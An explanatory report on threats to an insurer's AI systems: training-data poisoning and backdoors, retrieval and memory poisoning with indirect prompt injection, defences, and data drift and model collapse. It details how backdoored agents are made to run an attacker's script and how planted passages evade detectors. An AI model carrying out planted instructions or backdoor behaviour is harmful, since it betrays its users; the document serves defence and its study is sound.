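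Zhang and colleagues then lowered the dose of the gibberish attack in steps and found that it clearly survived at 0.001%. But all their models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so each percentage was also a fixed count, and the experiment couldn't show which mattered. The 0.001% dose was 1 million tokens, and the next dose down, 100,000 tokens, was not clearly enough. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens, and succeeded with 420,000 tokens. The two sets of results are quite consistent when measured in tokens, even though the documents differed and only Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after post-training.

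Raising the percentage of poison in a dataset of fixed size also raises the number of poisoned examples, so an experiment that does this can't show which of the two matters. *Thought-Transfer*, for example, reports that success rose from zero in clean data to over 80% at 2% poison, which either could explain. To separate them, researchers have to hold the number of poisoned examples steady while changing the amount of clean data, as Souly and colleagues did. A 2026 fine-tuning study did find that the percentage mattered, so the question is still open for some kinds of training.

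Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's training data, based partly on an estimate that edits to Wikipedia could poison 0.27% of Dolma. That estimate is too high, and the error appears to be theirs. They put Wikipedia at 4.3% of Dolma, probably by misreading 4.3 billion tokens as a percentage. The corrected estimate is about 0.009%, which is less than a tenth of the share they poisoned in most of their attacks but still nine times the share at which gibberish survived.

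### A backdoor that makes an agent act

Hu and colleagues' study comes closest to a realistic attack, because the planted behaviour is dangerous and the models went through full post-training on clean data. Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned each into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change that script at any time without modifying the model again.

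The researchers compared two triggers for the backdoor. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker has to get to the agent, for instance by putting it on a web page that the agent reads. The other was an ordinary string, a file path containing a company's name, which can turn up without the attacker's help. Someone at that company who asked the agent to work on such a file would set off the backdoor by accident.

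Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents were sample conversations in which an agent responds to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary-looking technical prose, such as changelogs and forum answers, which stated that the command goes with the trigger. The prose worked much better. The researchers think the model learns a habit that later training overwrites when it sees the conversations, but learns something more like a fact from the prose. This makes defence harder, because a filter could look for stray conversation transcripts in web data but would have little reason to remove a changelog.

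With the prose documents and the ordinary trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The researchers counted this way because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The agent issued the command in 50.9% of individual attempts. The rare trigger was far less effective, producing the command on 10.5% of prompts and in 1.8% of attempts. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and the poisoned models matched clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

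Larger models were more vulnerable. The figure was 92.7% for the largest model, 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. Each is an average of three runs, and the runs varied widely (from 24.4% to 83.5% at 1.7 billion parameters). Nobody has shown that the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

The main dose of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller doses, mostly in one run each. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. With 250 documents, the rate was zero in all five runs.

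Those zeros don't necessarily refute Souly and colleagues. The documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held about 50,000 tokens, an eighth as many as in the gibberish experiments. The 2,500-document run, with about 500,000 tokens, is a closer comparison. Its backdoor barely worked after post-training, whereas 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiments produced a strong backdoor in a model that hadn't been post-trained. Either the harder behaviour or the extra training could explain the difference.

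The smaller doses also don't settle whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents matters. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. The models had different amounts of clean data, so the poison made up 0.07%, 0.025% and 0.01% of the total, respectively. The peak in the middle model is probably due to random variation between runs, since neither the constant number nor the falling percentage explains it.

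Zhang and colleagues showed that the effects of poisoned data survive post-training. Souly and colleagues say they didn't test this in a realistic form, although Hu and colleagues describe both earlier studies as showing it. The best evidence so far for a planted behaviour that would do real damage in a finished product comes from experiments with hundreds of thousands of poisoned documents.

### False facts without a trigger

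Some attackers would rather have a model mislead everybody. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of attack for medicine in *Nature Medicine*. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset for language models, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann leads the team, says they did the study because medical models trained on web text take in a lot of unverified information.

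The researchers' main result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, was that harmful content increased by 4.8% when they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles, which they had generated with a language model for $5. That price doesn't include getting the articles into anyone's training data.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that standard language benchmarks showed no change. There was no hidden trigger, so a tester could have found the problem by asking the right questions about vaccines, but general benchmarks include few such questions.

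Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a structured database of medical facts and how they relate. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about a fifth of the answers it flagged were harmless. The method needs a trustworthy reference, which medicine has. An insurer that wanted to catch false statements about repair products would have to build its own.

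This study poisoned 0.001% of 100 billion training tokens, the same dose at which Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor clearly worked, but harmful answers rose only modestly. A likely reason is that the dataset also contains a great deal of accurate text on vaccines, which counteracts the false articles, whereas a backdoor's rare trigger appears nowhere else in the training data. If so, the number of poisoned documents needed to teach a false fact should grow with the amount of true text on the subject, rather than stay nearly constant. Obscure subjects would then be the easiest to poison, and a little-known repair product with a few dozen web pages about it would be a much easier target than vaccines.

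## What can poisoned documents do when a system retrieves them?

An attacker who wants the insurer's assistant to repeat a falsehood about a repair product can plant a document where the assistant will look it up, without altering the training data. This is called retrieval poisoning, and it can target a document store, a web page or an agent's memory. *TRIS* (2026), a proposed defence, points out that the attacker needs access only to the documents, not to the model.

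### How the assistant finds its passages

The insurer's software cuts each document into short passages and uses an encoder model to turn each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. When a claims handler asks how many hours of labour the insurer allows for replacing a front bumper, the software turns the question into an embedding too and scores every passage by how similar its embedding is to the question's.

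A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, (0.8, 0.6) for the question and (0.6, 0.8) for a passage about bumpers:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

A passage about windscreens with the list (1, 0) would score 0.8 and rank lower. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The software passes the top few passages, often five, to the model. The score depends on how closely a passage resembles the question, not on whether the passage is true or who wrote it.

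### The two conditions for an attack

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) write in *PoisonedRAG* that a planted passage must first be retrieved by the software and then sway the model towards the attacker's answer.

Their experiments tested passages written to meet only one of the conditions. Planted passages that merely repeated the question always reached the model, but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Passages that stated the falsehood, with no wording added to help the search component find them, made up about half of what it retrieved from one store, and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions. In another store, the search component retrieved nearly all of these passages and the attack always worked. A false document that is simply on topic may therefore meet the first condition without any special effort.

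In the main test, Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each of 100 questions in a store of 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. It did so for 99% with a store of 5.2 million passages and 91% with a store of 8.8 million. The attacker could not read the store or query the model. A large store offers little protection, probably because a planted passage competes only with the few others that closely match the same question.

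But the system retrieved five passages per question, the same number the attacker had planted, and in the main test about 96% of the retrieved passages were planted ones. The 97% figure therefore shows that a model will answer from false passages when it is given almost nothing else. It is much weaker evidence of what a model does when true and false passages disagree.

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) examines retrieval separately. The researchers planted 10 or 50 documents in stores of millions and counted how often at least one reached the top 20 results for questions the attacker had not prepared for. This rate varied substantially between retrievers, so the insurer's choice of retriever affects security as well as accuracy.

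### When only one passage is planted

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks limited to one poisoned passage per question. A version of PoisonedRAG that needs no knowledge of the retriever succeeded on 52% to 83% of questions, depending on the document collection and the model. The paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded on 84% to 98% across the same three collections. Its passages dismiss the correct answer as outdated, which exploits a model's tendency to favour recent information. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference.

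Both teams gave the attacker the exact question in advance, but an outsider would usually have to guess the wording. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested on models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo, which are now several generations old.

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran the PoisonedRAG attack on a small open model, Llama-3-8B. They used 100 questions from HotpotQA, a standard question set. Planting one passage per question put the attacker's answer into 60 responses, and planting five put it into 96. The attack worked almost as well on a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, where the attacker's answer appeared in 57 responses with one passage and 95 with five.

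Those counts include any response that contains the attacker's answer, even if the response rejects it. Seventeen responses contained it before anyone planted a passage. When Dahal and Xiong had a second model judge whether each response endorsed the false answer, the figure for one planted passage fell from 60 to 35, with nine unclear. Zou and colleagues checked some of their results by hand and found little difference, but their model rarely saw a true passage that could have made it less likely to endorse the false answer. Success rates for single planted passages may be too high in studies that only searched responses for the attacker's answer.

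### False statements and hidden instructions

A planted document can contain a false statement, such as a claim that a three-hour job takes nine hours of labour, or an instruction, such as one for the assistant to send the handler's notes to an outside address. In the narrow sense, indirect prompt injection means planting an instruction, but NIST uses the term for both. The distinction matters to defenders because each kind is caught by different checks.

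Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a language model to look for instructions in retrieved text. It caught 95% of the passages that contained an injected instruction, but only 10% of CorruptRAG's passages, and it wrongly flagged a fifth of the clean passages in the CorruptRAG test. A reviewer at the insurer would likewise find it harder to spot a wrong number of hours in a repair-cost guide than a command addressed to a machine.

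The Australian Cyber Security Centre's supply-chain guidance lists indirect prompt injection among the effects of poisoned data. The agency doesn't explain why, but the grouping makes sense because both prompt injection of this kind and data poisoning alter material that an organisation takes in from outside, and the organisation can block both by controlling that material. The guidance also recommends monitoring inputs and outputs for prompt injection. This might reveal an assistant that starts sending files to strangers, but it would probably miss a slightly wrong labour estimate.

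### Poisoned memory

A planted document can do harm for longer if the assistant keeps a memory between sessions. In an example from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), an email contains the false claim that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the claim as a preference could forward every later invoice, even when the email is no longer in its context.

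In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could plant false memories about a user in an AI assistant by hiding them in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. The attacker could not see the assistant's memory store or take part in later conversations. The attack worked only if the assistant stored the false memory, retrieved it in a later session and acted on it.

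GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories intended to change how it used tools, so this step depends heavily on the model. When separate software managed the memory, the full three-step attack produced the intended behaviour in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversational tests. Some defences reduced how often false memories were stored, but their effect varied by model and an attacker could adapt to them.

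The design of an agent's memory also matters. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems by planting one piece of text in one tool result and following agents through up to 60 earlier and later tasks. All five systems were susceptible, to different degrees. Sometimes the original entry stayed in memory and came up again. In other cases the agent acted on it and recorded what it had done, creating new poisoned entries that would remain even if the original were deleted.

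*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of about 50% across six classes of memory attack. Attacks succeeded more often when agents read and wrote their memory more aggressively, and defences designed for prompt injection protected them only partially. An obvious response is to let the agent remember less, but this makes it less useful.

Pulipaka and colleagues cite industry reports, including one from Microsoft's Defender team, as evidence that memory poisoning is practical in realistic settings, but the expert quoted in IT Pro regards it as mainly a researchers' demonstration so far. National agencies issued separate guidance on AI agents in May 2026.

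### Compared with poisoning a training set

| | Retrieval poisoning | Training poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One to five short passages per question in the main experiments, plus a way into the store | 250 documents for a simple backdoor; about 500,000 in the main test of a dangerous one |
| Speed | As soon as the software indexes the document | After the next training run, perhaps months later |
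| Reach | Systems that search that store or page, mostly on questions the attacker expected | Everyone who uses the model, and possibly users of models built on it |
| Reversal | Delete the passage | Retrain, or train further on clean data with uncertain results |

Poisoning retrieved documents takes less effort than planting a backdoor if the attacker wants to corrupt the answer to a single question. The effort rises with each new subject, though, while a backdoor works on any input that contains its trigger. The number of users affected also depends on where the document is. A letter in the insurer's store affects one company, while a public web page can affect every assistant that searches the web. Chatbots have already cited propaganda sites.

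Dahal and Xiong tested how well deletion works. On questions from Natural Questions, another standard set, planting five passages per question introduced the attacker's answer into 90 responses that had not contained it before. After the researchers removed those passages and reran the questions, the false answer disappeared from 87 of the 90. But they knew which passages to remove, while the insurer would first have to find them. Deletion also can't recover a payment that a handler has already approved. Poisoned memory is harder to reverse than a poisoned document store because the poisoned content is copied.

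### Restricting sources and controlling writes

All of these attacks require the attacker to get text into the store, which is why the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends using trusted and reputable sources. The insurer could restrict the store to its own policy wordings and a licensed repair guide, and leave out correspondence, which anybody can write. But then the assistant couldn't answer questions about a claimant's letters. As a compromise, the insurer could keep each claim's correspondence in a separate store that the assistant searches only for questions about that claim.

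Write controls limit which people and programs can add or change documents. The insurer could require a second person to approve changes to policy wordings, and it could log who made each change, which would help it find a bad passage later. Approval slows updates, however, and fast updating is one of the main attractions of retrieval. An employee with write permission can also still plant a document.

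A similar defence for memory is to stop outside content from creating lasting entries without review. IT Pro's experts suggest recording where and when each memory originated, setting unverified memories to expire, and keeping a person in charge of irreversible actions such as payments. The last measure limits the damage even if all the earlier defences fail.

### Labels, warnings and filters

The insurer could label each passage with its source, so that the model and the handler can distinguish a figure in the repair guide from one in a garage's letter. The insurer's own software has to attach the label when the document arrives, because an attacker can write anything inside the document. An instruction to prefer the newest source could help an attack like CorruptRAG, because a newly planted document really is recent.

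A model may also respond badly to a warning. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the model endorsed the false answer from one planted passage more often. The rate rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. The instruction didn't identify which passages were unreliable, so the study didn't test source labels, but the result is a reason not to rely on the model's own judgement. Labels are probably more useful to the handler, who can open the source, and to whoever has to delete everything from one sender, than to the model.

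One kind of filter screens for planted passages by looking for high perplexity, a sign of unnatural text. In one test in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), such a filter caught every passage from two attacks but missed 96% of those from a third, PoisonedRAG, whose false statements read fluently because a language model had written them.

Another kind of detector looks for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores. In Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA test, two of these detectors caught 59 of the 60 affected responses when one passage was planted. With five planted passages they caught none of 96, probably because no passage stood out when nearly all were planted. An insurer that tested its detector against only one planted document would get a very misleading result. According to the summary in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a broader benchmark of 13 attacks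 and seven defences showed that combined defences do better than single ones but still leave some risk.

### Answering separately and voting

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that doesn't need to identify the bad passage. In its simplest form, the model answers the question from each passage separately, without seeing the others, and the software then combines the answers. A planted passage, whether it contains a falsehood or an instruction, can therefore corrupt only the answer based on it.

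Suppose the assistant retrieves five passages for the bumper question. The correct answer is three hours, and every planted passage says nine. If all the genuine passages contain the correct answer, a majority vote still returns three hours when two passages are planted, but returns nine when three are.

Genuine passages are often less helpful than that. Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked 50 ordinary questions and found that for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. The last column of the table assumes only two do. The others lead the model to answer "I don't know", which doesn't count as a vote. The planted passages displace these others first.

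| Planted passages | Vote if all genuine passages help | Vote if only two genuine passages help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1, correct | 2 to 1, correct |
| 2 | 3 to 2, correct | 2 to 2, tie |
| 3 | 2 to 3, wrong | 2 to 3, wrong |

The correct answer wins only when helpful genuine passages outnumber planted ones, which Xiang and colleagues describe as a basic limit. In a tie, the assistant could show the handler both answers and their sources. The insurer could also limit each outside source to one of the five passages. A garage that planted three letters would then get only one vote, unless it sent them under different names.

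Written answers are harder to count than numbers because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest". One of Xiang and colleagues' methods counts keywords across the separate answers, discards the rare ones and has the model write a final answer from the rest. With ten passages, this takes eleven calls to the model instead of one.

The defence cut attack success from over 90% to about 10%. On a set of questions about current events, the keyword method answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one planted passage out of ten.

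Dahal and Xiong later tested an adapted version, with weaker results. With one planted passage, the defence reduced the number of responses containing the false answer from 64 to 42 on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, it prevented 15 such responses but introduced 15 new ones. This may be because many HotpotQA questions require combining facts from more than one passage, which a model can't do if it sees each passage alone. With five planted passages, the model endorsed the false answer on 57% of the Natural Questions items that had a clear verdict and 71% of the HotpotQA ones. Voting could not have helped on questions where every retrieved passage was planted.

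Another defence in the same test, adapted from TrustRAG, filters out suspicious passages and compares the rest with what the model learned in training. With one planted passage, the model still endorsed the planted claim in 11 of 100 responses on HotpotQA and 7 on Natural Questions. But on 200 HotpotQA questions without poison, the judging model couldn't classify 147 of the defended answers as correct or incorrect, so the protection may come partly from vague answers. The method would also be weakest on the insurer's own rates and policy terms, which aren't in a downloaded model's training data.

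## How does data drift degrade a system that nobody has attacked?

The insurer's fraud classifier learned from past claims, and its parameters stay fixed until it is retrained. Meanwhile, cars, repair prices and fraudsters' methods change, so the classifier can make more errors over time even if the software works perfectly and nobody has tampered with it.

### Three kinds of change

Let X stand for what the classifier sees in a claim, such as its type, cost and mileage, and Y for the correct answer, honest or fraudulent. P(X) is how often each kind of claim arrives, P(Y) is how common fraud is, and P(Y|X) is how likely a claim with given features is to be fraudulent. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, splits the overall pattern into two factors:

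P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

Sometimes only P(X) changes. After a hailstorm, the insurer may receive far more windscreen claims than usual, each no more likely to be fraudulent than before. What the classifier learned about these claims is as accurate as before, but if it was trained on few of them and classifies them badly, it will now make more errors.

P(Y) can also change while honest and fraudulent claims each look the same as before. Suppose 5% of claims are fraudulent, and the receipt is missing from 40% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones. The chance that a claim without a receipt is fraudulent is:

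(0.05 × 0.40) ÷ (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 17%

If a recession raises fraud to 10% of claims, the same calculation gives 31%. A classifier trained before the recession would still score the claim at 17%.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and correct outputs. In the recession, it followed from the change in P(Y), but it can also happen on its own. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy shadows on a chest X-ray, which doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

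Sources define these terms differently. *Frouros* (2022), a software library for detecting drift, uses "data drift" for changes in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, while "Learning under Concept Drift" uses "concept drift" for any change in the overall pattern. In the AI Data Security sheet, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies define data drift as a change in the input data, but list concept drift as one of its three causes. An insurer buying a "drift monitor" should therefore ask which kind of drift it measures.

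| Cause in the AI Data Security sheet | The agencies' example | At the insurer | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change upstream in the data pipeline | Miles become kilometres | A supplier's mileage feed switches units | P(X), and also P(Y\|X), because a recorded 80,000 now means 50,000 miles |
| Completely new data | A new type of malware | The first claims for electric-car batteries | P(X), which now includes claims the classifier never learned to judge |
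| A new context for inputs and outputs | After a merger, legitimate access to files looks like an attack | A repair method that once suggested fraud becomes standard | P(Y\|X) |

The agencies don't present their list of causes as complete, and it doesn't include a simple change in how common an outcome is, which is what happened in the recession.

### Comparing old inputs with new ones

An operator can look for drift by comparing a sample of the training data with a sample of recent inputs. Banks often do this for credit-scoring models with the population stability index (PSI), which has become something of an industry standard, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The analyst sorts both samples into the same categories, calculates the following for each category, and adds up the results:

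(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table works through a shift in the insurer's claims.

| Claim type | Share in training | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodywork | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Windscreen | 30% | 30% | 0 × ln(1) = 0 |
| Theft | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

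By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate change, and 0.25 or more a significant change that requires action. The insurer's 0.063 counts as little change, although theft claims have risen from a fifth of the total to nearly a third. These bands are a convention, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2.

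Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, objects that fixed bands ignore sample size. A small sample can produce a high index by chance. Ba recommends a correction that other statisticians published in 2021. It multiplies the index by nm ÷ (n + m), where n and m are the sample sizes, and compares the result with a standard statistical cut-off. For three categories and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the cut-off is 5.99. With 1,000 claims in each sample, the insurer's result is 500 × 0.063, or about 31, so the shift is almost certainly real. With 100 claims in each, the result is about 3, which could easily be chance.

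Large samples cause the opposite problem. If the insurer compared 20,000 old claims with 20,000 new ones, a move from 50/30/20% to 49/30/21% would exceed the cut-off, though hardly anyone would retrain a classifier over so small a change. The test can show that the inputs have changed, but not that the change is harmful.

The index also fails on completely new data, the second cause in the agencies' list. If the training set had no battery claims, their old share is zero and the formula divides by zero. Some analysts avoid this by counting the category's contribution as zero, but this hides the change they were looking for. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, that still works when a share is zero.

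For numbers such as repair costs, analysts can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which needs no categories. It compares the share of each sample at or below every value and reports the largest gap. If 60% of the old claims cost £1,000 or less but only 45% of the new ones do, the gap at that point is 0.15. If that is the largest gap, it is significant with 1,000 claims in each sample (where the cut-off is about 0.06) but not with 100 (about 0.19). *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* used this test in a monitor for a model that reads X-rays. The monitor flagged a sudden switch to images from another manufacturer's equipment, and the model was also less accurate on those images.

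Both methods examine one feature at a time. An insurer that tested 100 unchanged features every month at the 5% level would get about five false alarms a month, so it would need to correct for the number of tests.

### Why the index misses concept drift

Suppose the mix of claims stays at 50%, 30% and 20%, but better tracking devices make it hard to fake a car theft, and fraudulent garages discover that nobody checks windscreen invoices.

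| Claim type | Claims per 1,000, before and after | Fraudulent before | Fraudulent after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodywork | 500 | 20 (4%) | 20 (4%) |
| Windscreen | 300 | 6 (2%) | 24 (8%) |
| Theft | 200 | 20 (10%) | 2 (1%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 46 (4.6%) | 46 (4.6%) |

Each category's new share equals its old share, so every term contains ln(1), which is zero, and the index is zero. It would stay at zero even if the insurer collected a million claims. The total amount of fraud is also the same. But the classifier would keep sending theft claims for investigation and passing windscreen claims, and most of the fraud it was good at finding would have disappeared.

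Monitoring the classifier's outputs wouldn't help in this example either, because a fixed model given the same mix of inputs produces the same mix of scores. The insurer can discover the change only by finding out which claims were fraudulent.

### Labels that arrive late

Tracking accuracy is the most direct way to detect harmful drift, but it requires correct answers, which can take a long time to arrive. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a lender that takes on 100 customers and predicts that five will default within 12 months. The lender has to wait a year to check the prediction. Banks use stability measures to get some warning in the meantime.

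That warning can be false. In another of du Pisanie and colleagues' examples, a scoring model treats customers with several recent credit enquiries as risky. A new lender enters the market and looks up everyone's credit record for its marketing. Every customer gains an enquiry and appears riskier, although nobody's ability to repay has changed. A stability measure can't distinguish this from the arrival of a different group of customers.

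The insurer may also never correctly label a fraudulent windscreen claim that passes, because investigators mostly look at claims that the classifier has flagged. The insurer could fix this by investigating a random sample of claims regardless of their scores. In the example above, 100 randomly chosen windscreen claims would contain about eight frauds instead of the expected two. Investigations cost money, and most of these would find nothing, but they would reveal a change that no comparison of inputs could.

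A sample can also become unrepresentative. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) warns about spot checks that keep the old mix of cases after the population has changed. Suppose the classifier gets 5% of car claims and 20% of van claims wrong, and the insurer checks 90 car claims and 10 van claims each month. The measured error rate is 6.5%. If vans grow to half of all claims, the true error rate rises to 12.5%, but the monthly check still gives 6.5%. Here a simple comparison of the sample's inputs with those of current claims would show the insurer that its sample was out of date.

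### Drift detection during the pandemic

The agencies cite a study by Kore and colleagues when they recommend that operators of high-stakes systems analyse the input data directly as well as monitoring performance. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 patients, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Ontario. A model checked each image for 14 conditions. Kore and colleagues tracked the model's accuracy and ran three drift detectors that needed no labels. One compared compressed versions of the images, another compared the model's outputs, and the third combined the two.

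The main measure of accuracy was AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC barely changed when COVID-19 arrived. The combined detector, which compared samples of 500 images from different months, flagged both the start and the end of the first wave, though with a delay.

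Kore and colleagues then created artificial drift by replacing part of the recent sample with one kind of patient. The combined detector flagged the change when they replaced 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 they had to replace 30%. They couldn't explain the difference. Detection also depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 X-rays in each sample, which a small clinic might need months to collect, the detector flagged extra male patients once they made up 40% of the sample. With 500, it missed them even at 50%.

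The study shows that a model's inputs can drift while its accuracy score stays stable. It is weaker evidence that drift detectors prevent harm, because the model's measured accuracy didn't fall. However, the score covered only 14 categories established before COVID-19, so a model could do well on all of them and still have no way to report the new disease.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a drift alarm can go off when nothing important has changed. The researchers altered the internal numbers that two X-ray models computed from each image, in ways that could not affect the models' answers. A detector that monitored those numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that monitored the models' outputs raised none. When the images themselves were changed in 30 ways, such as by blur or brightness, the first detector raised an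 alarm 97% of the time and the second 52%. Both models performed poorly even on unaltered images, so the results are more informative about the detectors than about safety in hospitals.

### What drift cost in hospital models

More recent studies have followed models for several years. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model to estimate each patient's chance of admission, using 133,814 emergency-department visits in Western Australia from 2016 and 2017. They then ran it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, as if it had been in use throughout.

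The stability index for patients' main complaint was above 0.25, the usual rule-of-thumb threshold for action, in all but one quarter. But the model's average AUROC over the six years was 0.875, slightly better than its 0.860 in training. Anyone looking only at the AUROC would have concluded that the drift was harmless.

The hospital would have used the model to predict how many beds it needed, by adding up the patients' chances of admission. That prediction was wrong by an average of 0.04 beds a day on the training data and 7.42 in the simulation. The model still ranked patients well but had lost its calibration, meaning that a 30% score no longer meant a 30% chance of admission. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the ranking. The insurer could have the same problem if it used its classifier's scores to decide how many investigators to hire.

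In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, a similar simulation published in May 2026, the model's ranking and bed predictions both got worse without retraining. Its AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its daily bed error rose from 2.73 to 10.6.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked for causes of drift in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted deaths in hospital within two weeks. Their drift detector raised alarms when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and the model became less accurate for several groups of patients. An upgrade to a more sensitive version of a third test had no detectable effect. Staff might have expected the opposite, since new equipment is easier to notice than a gradual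 change in what doctors order.

All three studies replayed old records, whereas Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, examined four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation. None kept the performance it had shown in testing before release, and calibration drifted in all four. This is only one organisation, but together with the simulations it is a good reason to monitor calibration as well as ranking. Yet only 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample did any monitoring after introducing AI in 2024, according to a survey cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

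### Drift in language-model systems

The insurer's assistant can go out of date even if the questions it receives stay the same. A handler asking for the standard labour rate in 2026 types the same words as in 2024, but the correct answer has changed. This is concept drift, and a monitor that compares questions will miss it. The language model's own knowledge stops where its training data ends.

Retrieval can supply newer facts, provided somebody maintains the document store. If the insurer adds the 2026 rate card but leaves the 2024 one in place, the two match the question equally well, and the search component may return either. Giving each document an owner and an expiry date would help more than a drift test. The insurer could also keep a list of questions whose answers change, and check the assistant's replies to them whenever it issues new rates.

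A hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, can change while the world and the questions stay the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that this showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability.

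The reply is correct, but the change would still matter to a customer. If the insurer's payment software expected a bare number and the assistant began to write a sentence around it, payments would fail even if the number was correct. The insurer avoids this risk because it downloaded its model and can check that the file hasn't changed. Customers of a hosted model can request a fixed version, if the provider offers one, and run the same test questions every day. They need the tests even with a fixed version because providers eventually retire old versions.

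### Training on generated text

Newer language models may also train on text that older ones wrote. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of repeating this over several generations in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later generations produced increasingly strange and repetitive text. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits.

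This is called model collapse, and rare content disappears first. If a fact appears in 0.1% of the texts a model produces, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of missing it. The next model then has no example of the fact to learn from, so it can't pass it on to later models. For the insurer, unusual repairs would disappear before common ones.

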